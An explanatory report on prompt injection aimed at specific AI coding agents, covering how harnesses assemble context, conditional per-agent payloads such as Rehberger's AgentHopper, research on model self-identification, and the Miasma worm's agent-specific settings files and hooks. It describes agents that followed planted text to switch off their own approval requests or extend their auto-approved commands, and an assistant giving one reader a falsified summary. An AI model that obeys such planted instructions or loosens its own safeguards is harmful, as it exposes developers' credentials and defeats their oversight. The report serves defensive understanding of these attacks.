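# Prompt injection that targets particular AI coding agents

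## What AI coding agents read and how planted instructions reach them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will later read, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. The attack can do more harm through an AI coding agent than through a chatbot that only produces text. Agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot can read a code project, edit its files and run commands on the developer's computer, so a hijacked agent can send the developer's passwords to the attacker.

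An attacker can write one set of instructions for every coding agent or tailor them to particular products, because products differ in which files they load, which tools they offer and when they ask for permission. AgentHopper, a researcher's demonstration, used planted text with different instructions for different agents, and the Miasma worm used separate files for different agents. Both relied on the way coding agents ordinarily gather the text they read.

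### From request to result

When a developer opens a project and types "fix this bug", the model receives far more than those three words. Before calling the model, the harness (the software around it) assembles the context, which is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the order for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The context begins with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the instructions specific to the model in use. The harness then adds a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, any standing guidance from the developer's own settings, further guidance collected from several sources, a note of the working directory and, last, the developer's request.

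The system prompt is the vendor's standing instructions, placed at the start of the context. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small teaching agent whose 33-line system prompt specifies the model's role, the tools it may request and the conditions for finishing.

The model now either writes a final message, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call by giving the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a file to open or a command to run. The model cannot open the file itself. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a harness with stricter permissions, which treats every tool call as a proposal to read, write or execute something and either carries it out or refuses it.

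The permission step decides whether a tool call runs. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that the Codex harness can pause the turn until the developer answers "allow" or "deny". Claude Code applies a general permission mode to the session and also checks calls against written rules, starting with prohibitions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a manual mode that asks before file edits and shell commands. Since version 2.1.283, however, interactive terminal sessions have started by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the developer. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that even manual permissions do not produce a prompt for every action, because rules and saved approvals let some calls through. A planted instruction may therefore lead to a tool call that no one is asked to approve.

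The harness runs the permitted call, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits those files, and runs the tests again. Each step adds more text to the context. Ark averaged 7.1 tool calls across ten small maintenance tasks, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

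The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness must resend the context every time. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence the model read at the second step is still in the prompt at the twentieth, unless the harness has compacted the conversation into a summary. Ark resends only its four most recent steps, so a planted sentence would soon drop out of the history.

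### Text that the developer did not write

Very little of what accumulates in this way comes from the person who typed the request.

| Material | Who may have written it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or a Cursor rule | Any contributor to the project, or a stranger who shared the file online | Usually at the start of the session |
| Source code, comments, READMEs, file names | Any contributor to the project | When the agent lists, searches or opens files |
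| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, almost anyone | When the agent fetches them |
| Package manifests and documentation | The authors of the package | When the agent reads up on a dependency |
| Web pages | The owner of the site, or its commenters | When the agent searches or browses |
| Descriptions of outside tools | Whoever runs the tool server | At the start, or when the agent first needs the tool |
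| Tool results | Whoever wrote the file, record or program behind the result | After each call |

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) catalogues attacks through nearly all of these routes. The route through an issue is typical. According to the technology news site The Stack, when a developer using Copilot refers to an issue, the model requests it through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools), and the editor adds the response to what the model reads next. File names can carry instructions too. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in another coding agent, Windsurf, whose harness copied file names into the prompt.

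The model must read tool descriptions to know what it can request, so a description can influence the model even if the agent never uses the tool. These descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like configuration. Codex places them ahead of the developer's request. By default, Claude Code first loads only the tools' names and the MCP server's own instructions, then fetches full descriptions on demand. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a session, as Bolin mentions. The list a developer inspected may therefore no longer be current.

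Instruction files deserve the most attention because a harness loads them for the model to obey. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md after the system prompt, inside a user message or, with some models, as a message with the system role. The harness also rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after each compaction, so instructions there outlast anything the agent picked up from a README. *Authority Is Not a String* instead treats everything from the repository as untrusted, including project configuration, because any contributor can change it. It treats the developer's request, the system prompt the developer configured and the developer's private settings as trusted. This division is better for understanding attacks, because a developer who clones a stranger's project has not written its CLAUDE.md and may well not have read it.

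Developers also import such guidance deliberately, for example through agent skills, which are shareable packages of instructions. Liu and colleagues report that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. That figure includes problems such as credential theft and backdoors, not only planted instructions, but it suggests that text from unknown authors can enter an agent's context with little checking.

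### Why the model can follow the wrong author

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while doing someone else's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the idea that an attacker with no direct access to an application can still steer it by placing text where the application is likely to retrieve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction.

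Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a vulnerable program passes them to the database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so that the database cannot execute the rest, whatever it contains. David C argues that this kind of fix isn't possible in a language model, which receives one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and predicts the next one, without any step that separates instructions from data.

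Vendors label the text in a model's context. In OpenAI's interface, every item has a role, and the roles rank from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Training can teach a model to give more weight to the higher roles and make it less likely to follow commands inside tool results, and David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. But the labels are also text that the model processes, and no separate mechanism enforces them. He concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection the way they can rule out SQL injection. This is a forecast about a changing technology, but the reasoning behind it applies to every agent in this section.

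Coding makes the problem worse because a good agent is supposed to follow some of the instructions it finds in files. If a README lists a setup step for the tests, the developer wants the agent to perform it. Liu and colleagues observe that an attacker can use the same neutral tone to present a harmful action as a routine project requirement. An agent that ignored all instructions in files would be safe from this attack but would not be very useful.

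The harness also cannot easily correct the mistake afterwards. A tool call consists of a name and arguments, with no record of which sentence in the context led the model to propose it. At the permission step, a command therefore looks the same whether it follows from the developer's request or from a planted comment.

### Model, harness and product

An attacker has to distinguish between the model, the harness and the product, which people conflate in everyday speech. The model is the trained network that reads the context and proposes actions. The harness builds the context, provides the tools and enforces the permissions. The product is what the developer installs and knows by name. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026)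 names four elements that a harness must have (a loop, tools, context management and control over actions) and finds all four in Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex.

Harnesses and models can be combined in different ways. Claude Code lets the developer switch between Sonnet and Opus, two of Anthropic's models, during a session. Cursor runs models from several companies. Liu and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Claude models work in Cursor's harness as well as Anthropic's own. A single harness can also support several products. Chen describes one Codex harness that runs the command-line tool, the web version, the desktop app and the editor extension, and is also embedded in JetBrains products and Xcode. Anthropic similarly offers Claude Code's loop to other developers, according to its *How the agent loop works*. OpenHands can run Claude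 Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable backends.

The model largely determines whether a given wording works, while the harness determines which files load automatically, what the tools can do and which actions need approval. In a comparison of five harnesses, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted 34 tools in Gemini CLI, 23 in Codex and only 4 by default in OpenHands. A payload that depends on a particular tool fails in a harness that lacks it, no matter how readily the model follows instructions.

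These differences change over time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* found no comprehensive system of hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) in the Codex version it examined. Barbaste and colleagues, who compared the same harnesses across one quarter of 2026, saw Codex adopt Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word. Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md. Each such change can stop a payload written for one agent from working, or make it work on a second agent.

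### Generic and targeted payloads

A payload is the planted content meant to cause the harmful action. A harmless example of a generic payload is a note in a project's README with an instruction for any agent that reads it to put the word "heron" in its next commit title. A targeted payload is one the attacker chose or wrote for a particular agent. For example, the note could contain an instruction for Claude Code to use "heron" and another for Cursor to use "otter", with none for other agents. The attacker could instead put the "otter" instruction in a Cursor rule, which Cursor loads as guidance and other agents normally do not.

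The conditional note works only if the model can tell which product it is running in, and often it can. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes an architecture, which it attributes to Claude Code, Codex and similar harnesses, in which the harness builds the system prompt from parts that include an identity.

A real attack may rely on a harmful action that is possible in only one product. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw that let planted text lead Copilot to loosen its own approval settings. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025. The same text would not have worked on an agent with different settings.

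Attackers have less control than these examples may suggest. In Maloyan and Namiot's threat model, the least capable attacker can post issues, comments, documentation or web pages, and a more capable one can publish tools and skills. Neither can alter the system prompt or intercept what the developer types. They also do not know which agent will read a public README, which version it will be, or what model and permissions it will have. An attacker who wants to send each agent something different must therefore leave the choice until after the text is planted. That choice can happen in the model as it reads, in files and scripts on the developer's machine, or on a remote server that the agent contacts.

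Tailoring a planted instruction to a particular target may not be worth the trouble, because a capable agent fills in details that conventional malware would have to contain. This favours generic payloads. Liu and colleagues observed an agent following a planted instruction to find cloud credentials. It began by searching the whole disk, judged this inefficient, and narrowed the search to the home directory, so the attacker did not need to know the machine's layout.

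Liu and colleagues loaded a poisoned rule file, gave Cursor or Copilot an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands that the agent executed. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Trials in which the agent only discussed the planted instruction did not count as successes. The rates ranged from 41% to 84%, but they apply only to agents that have received the payload, and in real use many agents never open the file.

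A payload's success rate against one agent also differs from its success rate across everyone who might read the text. The overall rate is the sum of *w* × *s* over all agents, where *w* is the share of readers who use a given agent and *s* is the probability that the payload succeeds against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of readers use Cursor. A payload that works only on Cursor, in 80% of trials, succeeds with 20% of readers, while a generic payload that works 30% of the time on every agent succeeds with 30%. The targeted payload does better if the attacker can include an equally effective branch (a condition and the action attached to it) for every common agent without making the text so odd that the agents stop complying.

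## Instructions that tell each agent to do something different

An attacker can put several payloads in one text and rely on the model to pick the one that applies. Each payload is a conditional instruction, meaning a planted instruction that takes effect only if a stated condition holds. For example, the attacker might write, "If you are agent A, do this; if you are agent B, do that."

Agents routinely follow conditional instructions in legitimate tasks. *AgentArmor* (2025), which proposes a defence that analyses an agent's record of actions, gives the example of a user who wants a pickup rescheduled if a flight is more than two hours late and confirmed otherwise. The agent looks up the flight, finds a three-hour delay and reschedules. The model itself compares the delay with the limit and proposes the matching tool call. A planted list of instructions for different agents relies on the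 same ability, but its conditions are written by an attacker instead of the user.

heise online's *39C3*, a news report on a conference talk about such attacks, likens the technique to the "if" and "case" statements of ordinary programming. The comparison fits the form of the text better than its execution. A processor tests a condition against a stored value and gets the same answer every time. A language model produces a likely continuation of everything in its context, so a condition can seem partly true, and two runs of the same agent can end differently.

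### What the model checks a condition against

An injected instruction that depends on the agent's name relies on the vendor having put that name in the system prompt. An unofficial copy of Copilot's instructions, *System prompt of GitHub Copilot Agent Mode*, requires the model to answer "GitHub Copilot" when asked for its name. Vendors revise these prompts, so any such copy may be out of date.

A harness also tells the model other facts about the session, such as details of the sandbox, the network and the names of tools. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that the model acts on these statements whether or not they are true. In the harness it describes, the prompt told the model to use two tools that were missing from the tool list in the same request, although the model may have been able to load them on demand. The paper also points out that a harness with a different prompt for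 each model family can pick the wrong prompt when it reaches the model through a gateway, an intermediary that passes requests on. The model therefore checks the attacker's condition against a description of the session that can be wrong.

An attacker can make an instruction conditional on a tool that only one product offers, rather than on the agent's name. This should be somewhat more reliable, because the harness has to describe a tool to the model before the model can use it. An instruction can also depend on details about the user, if the harness gives them to the model. The first well-documented experiment with conditional instructions used such details.

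### One email, three recipients

In early 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the idea on Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which is a different product from GitHub Copilot. He explains in *Who Am I?*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that Copilot had the user's name, job title and manager available whenever it answered a prompt. Rehberger compares this with human intruders, who often begin by checking whose account they have broken into, though here the harness had already supplied that information.

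He sent one email to three people, himself included. Most of it was a biography of Albert Einstein, but it also contained a different instruction to Copilot for each recipient, whom it identified by name. Copilot was to greet the first reader as "Copirate", refuse the second access to the message, and summarise the biography for the third with some emojis, replacing the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology with the University of Washington.

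The three recipients then joined a video call, and each asked Copilot about the email. Each time, Copilot followed the instruction meant for that recipient. The third result is the most interesting because Copilot gave the reader the summary they wanted but changed one fact, placing the University of Washington in Zurich. The other two recipients got no summary and would have had no reason to suspect that a colleague had received a false one.

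Three readings of one email show that the method can work, but not how often. Rehberger notes that models follow instructions most of the time, but not always. In *Who Am I?*, a short note on the experiment, Willison (2024) points out that an attacker can plant text that activates only when it enters one particular person's context. Microsoft told Rehberger that the finding did not need immediate servicing.

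### AgentHopper

In August 2025 Rehberger published the Month of AI Bugs, a series that Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, describes as one report a day on security problems in different AI tools. Several reports described flaws that let planted text make a coding agent run any program the attacker chose. The last post, Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, combined four of these flaws in one text as a proof of concept for a computer virus that could spread from one coding agent to another.

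*Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides of his talk that December, describes two obstacles to a universal payload. Different agents have different exploitable flaws, and developers use different operating systems and processors. Rehberger dealt with the first by writing a list with a separate branch for each of GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. For the second he used conventional software. According to heise online, he wrote the virus program in Go, a programming language, so that it could run on several operating systems.

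| Branch | Weakness behind it | Vendor's response in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent could change a project setting and so switch off its own approval requests | Microsoft released a fix on 12 August |
| Amp Code | The agent could edit its own configuration and add a malicious tool server | Sourcegraph fixed it within days of a July report |
| Amazon Q Developer | The agent could use an automatically approved command to start other programs | AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released a fix on 17 July |
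| AWS Kiro | The agent could extend its own list of commands that need no approval | AWS released a fix on 1 August |

Three of the four branches exploited versions of the same design flaw, which is that an agent can rewrite the configuration that restrains it. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* traces the flaw to Copilot's ability to write files in the project without asking the developer. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* shows that Amp could also write outside the project folder, which let it reach settings in the user's private files. The three branches had to differ because each product uses its own names for its settings.

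Attackers may eventually not need separate branches for this kind of flaw. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* predicts that agents will learn their configuration options from their own documentation. If so, an attacker could inject a general goal and leave each agent to find the setting that achieves it.

AgentHopper's spread had four steps:

1. A developer's agent reads the planted text, follows the branch for its product, and downloads and runs the AgentHopper program.
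2. The program searches the developer's computer for code repositories, inserts the text into them and uploads the changes to GitHub.
3. Another developer, who may use a different agent, downloads the changed code and asks the agent to work with it.
4. The second agent follows its own branch, and the cycle begins again in that developer's repositories.

The model only picks a branch and carries out the first action, and an ordinary program does the rest. Because any of the four agents could read the code next, the program has to copy all four branches each time. If developers used the four products equally, a payload with a single branch could affect only about one in four of the next agents to read it, and a chain of infections would soon end.

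As safeguards, Rehberger's program asked for approval before it changed a repository, and he restricted downloads to certain internet addresses. All the vendors had patched the flaws by the time he published. He gave demonstrations but no success rate, so it is unknown how often the models in the four products followed the right branch or one meant for another product.

Such a list also becomes outdated as vendors patch their products. Rehberger told his audience that attackers could not get around the fixes by slightly rewording their text, because the vendors had changed what the products allow. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) explains that Amazon Q now asks the developer to confirm the commands concerned. Kiro does the same for changes to the settings involved, but only in its supervised mode. With this kind of fix, the model may still follow the instructions meant for it, but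 the action won't go ahead unless the developer approves it.

AWS says the attack on Kiro required local access to the system, but Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, describes a remote attacker who needs only to control some of the data that Kiro processes. AgentHopper's method of spreading fits Rehberger's description, since the planted text arrives with code that the developer has downloaded. Neither AWS nor Rehberger reports attacks on real users. The public record of the Copilot flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes an entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation as of 13 August 2025.

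### A harmless list read by four agents

In this version of the earlier README note about commit titles, the word is "heron" for agent A and "otter" for agent B, and there is no word for other agents. Four developers open the project, each with a different setup.

| Reader | Identity in the context | Branch that should fire | Where the outcome is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Product A | "heron" | The model may ignore the note or mention it to the developer |
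| Agent B | Product B | "otter" | The same |
| Agent C, which the note does not name | Product C | Neither | The model may take the note for a project custom and pick a word anyway |
| Product A running B's model | Product A, perhaps with the model's name as well | "heron", if the condition concerns the product | The model may answer to B's name, use both words or use neither |

Coding agents often run models made by other companies. Cursor, for example, can run Claude models, so an instruction addressed to "Claude" could mean Claude Code or any product running a Claude model. An attacker who has found a flaw in Claude Code's settings wants to reach only Claude Code. AgentHopper's four conditions all named products, which suits payloads that depend on a product's files and permissions. Naming a model would make more sense if the attacker had found wording that one company's models tend to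 obey.

A wrong choice matters little to the attacker in this example, since the commit title just contains the wrong bird or animal. With a real payload, following the wrong branch will often do nothing, because the agent changes a setting that its own harness never reads. The change can still do damage if the developer uses several agents in one project. Embrace The Red warns that one agent can overwrite the configuration of another, whose files are often in the same folder. An agent that follows a branch meant for another agent might then weaken one that the developer opens later.

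### How the choice can fail

A targeted branch has to pass three tests. The model must pick the branch meant for its product, it must then decide to follow it, and the harness must let the action through. If *r*, *c* and *h* are the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, the success rate against that agent is

*s* = *r* × *c* × *h*.

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the branch would succeed in 36% of trials. A generic payload needs no identification, so its *r* is 1. The evidence on *r* is mostly indirect, because it comes from experiments in which people ask models what they are, which is a different task from checking a name on a list against a name in the system prompt.

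#### No identity in the context

A model does not reliably identify itself correctly unless its context includes its name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their APIs, without a consumer product's system prompt. When asked questions such as which version of Claude they were, both models replied that they were Claude 2.0. The question was leading, which makes the result weaker evidence about self-knowledge but more relevant to a planted list of agent names, since the list also suggests possible identities. A model with no name in its context may identify itself as one of the agents listed.

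Lehr and colleagues then added one line about identity to the system prompt and gave the models a word-matching task. When the line identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model matched "GPT" with words such as "I" and "mine", and "Gemini" with words such as "they", in 98% of cases on average. When the line identified it as Gemini, the figure fell to 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less completely, from 81% with its true identity to 44% when identified as GPT.

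The experiment measured word matching, which is very different from running a command, and both models are now old. But it suggests that an identity line in the context can largely override what a model learned in training. An injected instruction that depends on the agent's name is therefore more likely to work when the harness states the product's name than when it doesn't.

#### A model that misreports what it is

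Models misidentify themselves often enough that researchers study these errors. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early classification of them, separated mistakes about a model's name from mistakes about its abilities. A model that claims another system's capability could follow the wrong instruction when the instructions depend on which tools an agent has. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

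*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 handwritten prompts that hid questions about identity inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks. The share of conversations in which a model claimed a wrong identity outright ranged from 0% to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. Newer versions often did better. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. The prompts were designed to cause confusion, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model would misjudge a plain condition about its identity.

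The best evidence about agents at work comes from *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which used decoy services to find out which models were driving automated attacks on them. An attacking agent had to state its model's name to get the credentials it was after. Across three of these services, agents gave the true name at some point in 89% of runs and a false one in 32%. The first name they gave was correct in 76% of runs. One agent running Grok-4.6 tried 69 different strings in 123 attempts. Many of the false names belonged to retired models. On one service, agents built on 13 of the 15 models in the study claimed at least once to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

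These error rates probably overstate the problem for an attacker who plants a condition, because an agent trying to get past a form has a reason to try any name that might be accepted, while a planted condition gives it no reason to guess. The rates also cover only how well agents identify their model, whereas AgentHopper's branches named products. Reports from users suggest that agents find it easier to identify the product.

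In *Cursor using or reporting wrong model*, JaskiratOberoi described a Cursor rule that asked for the model's name after each prompt. With Cursor's own Composer 2 model selected, the reported name changed from "Composer 2" to "Auto", and to GPT-5.1 on another computer. The same answer correctly identified the model as Cursor's agent. According to a reply in the thread, the system prompt assigns the label "Composer" or "Auto", and Composer 2 was handling the requests throughout. A reply in another Cursor forum thread, *The selected model does not match the actual model being used*, adds that models without a system prompt have no knowledge of themselves.

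Google's coding agent Antigravity gave a similar mixture of answers. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, ihssmaheel reports selecting Claude Opus 4.5 and getting the name of a different Claude model. Someone who replied asked their own copy the same question and got "I'm Antigravity". These are anecdotes, but they fit the result of Lehr and colleagues. The model can repeat the product's name if the harness includes it, but has to guess anything the harness leaves out.

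#### Two branches that both seem to apply

The agent in the last row of the table has one name for its product and another for its model, so it may match more than one branch. The same can happen when one harness supports several products, as Codex's does, or when OpenHands runs Claude Code as a backend. Programming languages have rules for such cases, and often the first matching branch runs. A list in ordinary English has no such rule unless the attacker writes one, and even then the model may not follow it. The model may follow the first matching branch, the most specific one, both, or neither.

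An attacker can reduce the overlap with narrower conditions, for example by requiring both a product name and a particular tool. But the model can misjudge each added condition, and each one makes the text longer and stranger. A branch that does not depend on the model's judgement, such as an instruction file that only one agent loads, avoids this problem.

#### A model that recognises the list as an attack

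A model may identify itself correctly and still refuse to follow the instructions meant for it. Project files rarely give different orders to competing products, so a model trained to resist prompt injection may treat such a list as suspicious. Pasquini and colleagues considered using prompt injection to make attacking agents name themselves, and found it generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5. They add that the attempt alerts the agent to a hostile environment. This is a serious problem for a list of instructions for different agents, because every agent also receives the instructions meant for the others.

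Instructions addressed to Copilot can reach different models, some more likely to refuse than others. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant of the models he tested in Copilot Chat, although he could still trick it reliably.

### Conditions on the user, the task or the date

A conditional instruction counts as a targeted payload here only if its condition distinguishes one agent from another. Rehberger's 2024 email does not qualify, because its conditions distinguished between recipients who all used the same assistant. He notes that conditions could also depend on whether the user is a manager, or on the task, with one action for a request to summarise and another for a request to translate.

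Real payloads can mix these types. The demonstration text for Kiro named the product and specified that the instructions applied to requests to explain, describe or read the file. The Copilot exploit included a condition on the operating system. Because the harness keeps earlier material in the context, a condition on the task or the date can be false when the agent first reads the text and become true later in the session. A condition on the agent's identity usually stays true or false throughout the session, unless the developer switches models.

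*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studied delayed conditions of this sort and found that several models and agents that mostly resisted a direct instruction were more likely to carry it out when it was set to take effect only after a later remark by the user. This does not show that lists of agent names work better than direct instructions. The paper mentions conditions on the user's identity and the type of application but does not test them, and the Qwen models often flagged the planted text as phishing.

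Some payloads affect many agents without containing a condition. Rehberger writes in his slides that prompt injections "often just work across agents". HiddenLayer, a security company, has described CopyPasta, an attack in which planted prompts spread from file to file through whatever coding agent reads them. In 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, reported an exploit that affected both Claude Code and Codex, with several Claude models and GPT-5.5. The developer only had to ask the agent to assess an outside library's code. When one instruction works on every product, adding a branch for each agent makes the payload longer and gives it another way to fail. AgentHopper needed its branches because the harmful action, a change to a particular product's settings or the use of a particular command, differed between agents.

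## Files and scripts that give each agent its own payload

Claude Code takes its project settings from one folder and Cursor takes its rules from another, so an attacker can plant a separate payload in each folder and rely on each product's normal startup to load it. If the attacker instead lists instructions for several agents in one text, the attack depends on each model identifying which ones apply to it.

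In the formula *s* = *r* × *c* × *h*, this makes *r*, the probability of picking the right branch, practically 1, because the product's own code specifies which file to open and no model has to compare names. The payload can still fail if the model refuses to follow it (*c*) or the harness blocks the action (*h*), though some files don't involve the model.

### Which product loads which file

Instruction files contain text for the model, while settings files contain values for the harness, such as permissions, hooks and the tool servers to start. The file names in the table come mainly from three accounts of attacks: StepSecurity (2026) on the Hades malware, Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, and Kaplan's *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (2026).

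| File in the project | Product that loads it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` | Claude Code | Instruct the model |
| `AGENTS.md` | Codex and many other agents, including Claude Code if there is no `CLAUDE.md` | Instruct the model |
| `.cursor/rules/` and `.cursorrules` | Cursor | Instruct the model |
| `.windsurfrules` | Windsurf | Instruct the model |
| `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | GitHub Copilot | Instruct the model |
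| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | Set permissions and define hooks |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI | Define hooks |
| `.codex/config.toml` | Codex | Set approval rules and the sandbox |
| `.mcp.json` | Claude Code | Add tool servers |
| `.vscode/settings.json` and `.vscode/mcp.json` | GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Change settings and add tool servers |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code itself | Run commands, for example when the folder opens |

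Embrace The Red reports that most agents act on AGENTS.md, so a payload there is closer to generic than targeted. Settings files are more specific because each harness looks in its own folder, but their formats can be so similar that an attacker has little to rewrite. In the Miasma attack of June 2026, the files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI were identical except for their location.

Planting such files requires more access than posting a comment on a public issue. The attacker needs permission to change the project, a maintainer who accepts the change, or a project of their own that the victim downloads. A reviewer may easily miss the files. Tenable, a security company, points out that a settings file with a malicious hook differs from a legitimate one only in the command it runs. Many teams also treat these files as personal preferences and review them less carefully than code.

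### How Miasma planted its files

Miasma is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It belongs to the Shai-Hulud family, which since September 2025 has spread mainly through poisoned packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. On 3 June 2026, Miasma also began to write directly into projects on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) documents this wave from the changes the worm left in five repositories owned by the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu. The best known, a website table component called mantine-datatable, had about 1,225 stars.

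The worm changed all five repositories within 49 seconds. Each commit (a recorded change to a project) had a message about updating dependencies, which included a standard tag that stops a project's automated checks from running. Each commit also named GitHub's automation account as its author, but anyone who can write to a repository can put any name in the author field, and none of the commits had a digital signature.

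SafeDep suspected a stolen access token but couldn't confirm it. *Miasma worm, Part 2* (Florescu, 2026) reports that GitHub's logs later showed the attacker had used a token created in January for Florescu's GitHub command-line tool. The attacker made the commits through GitHub's API from an address in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Florescu had wiped and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but this doesn't cancel tokens GitHub has already issued. He thinks the worm stole the token earlier through a poisoned package related to TanStack, a set of web development libraries, but he has no proof of this.

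When Florescu regained access to his account, he found a second commit on a side branch of every repository. These commits carried his own name, plausible messages and false dates, the earliest in November 2023. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, a follow-up published eight days after the attack, lists 808 commits that introduced the program, and all but three used the real maintainer's name. Searching for the suspicious automation account would therefore have missed nearly all of them, so both Florescu and SafeDep advise searching every branch for the program file instead.

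The commit on the main branch of mantine-datatable changed six files. One was the malicious program, and the other five were meant to start it.

| File | Product | What starts the program | Does a model decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | The harness runs a hook when a session starts | No |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI | The harness runs a hook when a session starts | No |
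| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor | The model reads a rule that presents the program as required project setup | Yes |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code | The editor runs a task when the folder opens | No |
| `package.json` | npm | Someone runs the project's tests | Only if an agent chooses to run them |

The worm acquired these routes gradually. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) traces the use of VS Code and Claude Code files to the earlier TanStack wave. In that wave, the Claude Code file was in the developer's home folder, where it could affect every project on that computer. A file in the project folder also reaches other people, because it is copied with the code. SafeDep found that the June wave added the files for Gemini CLI and Cursor. The attacker could support another product by adding one short file, without changing the program.

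That program was an encoded and encrypted JavaScript file of about 4.3 megabytes. It unpacked two parts, an installer for Bun (software that runs JavaScript) and the credential stealer. Florescu examined the stealer without running it in *The Bot That Never Was* (2026) and found code for collecting GitHub and npm tokens, keys for the main cloud services and the contents of password managers. The stealer uploaded what it collected to new public GitHub repositories. If it obtained a GitHub token that could change other projects, it planted the same files in them.

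In Florescu's case, SafeDep found that one of the repositories for stolen data appeared about 25 seconds before the first commit to mantine-datatable. This suggests that a script stored the stolen data and then immediately used the token against his projects.

### Which of the files are prompt injection

Only the Cursor file was a prompt injection. It contained text that the model could follow, question or ignore, and the program ran only if the model issued a command to run it through the harness. The files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI contained a command that the harness ran at the start of a session, without input from the model. The VS Code task needed no AI. SafeDep likens the hooks to install scripts, the commands that a package manager runs automatically when a developer installs a package.

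If the vendors switched to models that never followed planted instructions, the Cursor rule would fail, but the hooks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI would still run. If the vendors instead stopped their harnesses from running hooks found in projects, only the Cursor rule would still work.

In *Your agents answer to Hades*, written for the company Pillar Security, Fogel (2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that the two problems need different controls. The useful time to decide about a hook is before the harness runs anything from the project. Claude Code's permission checks apply to tool calls that the model proposes, and Fogel notes that a session-start hook does not pass through them. The hook can also run several times in one working day, because resuming a session, clearing it or compacting its history triggers it again. With the Cursor rule, the model's training and the permission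 step might both still stop the attack.

The npm test script is a less obvious case. An agent asked to fix a bug may run the project's tests to check its work, and the test command then starts the malicious program. The agent chose to run the tests without any instruction from planted text, and the choice was reasonable. Training the model to resist prompt injection would therefore not help, although a sandbox could limit the damage.

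An attacker could also use a hook for prompt injection, because Claude Code adds the output of a session-start hook to the model's context. Fogel considers this less reliable than running a command, because Claude Code labels the inserted text and the model may report a suspicious instruction to the developer.

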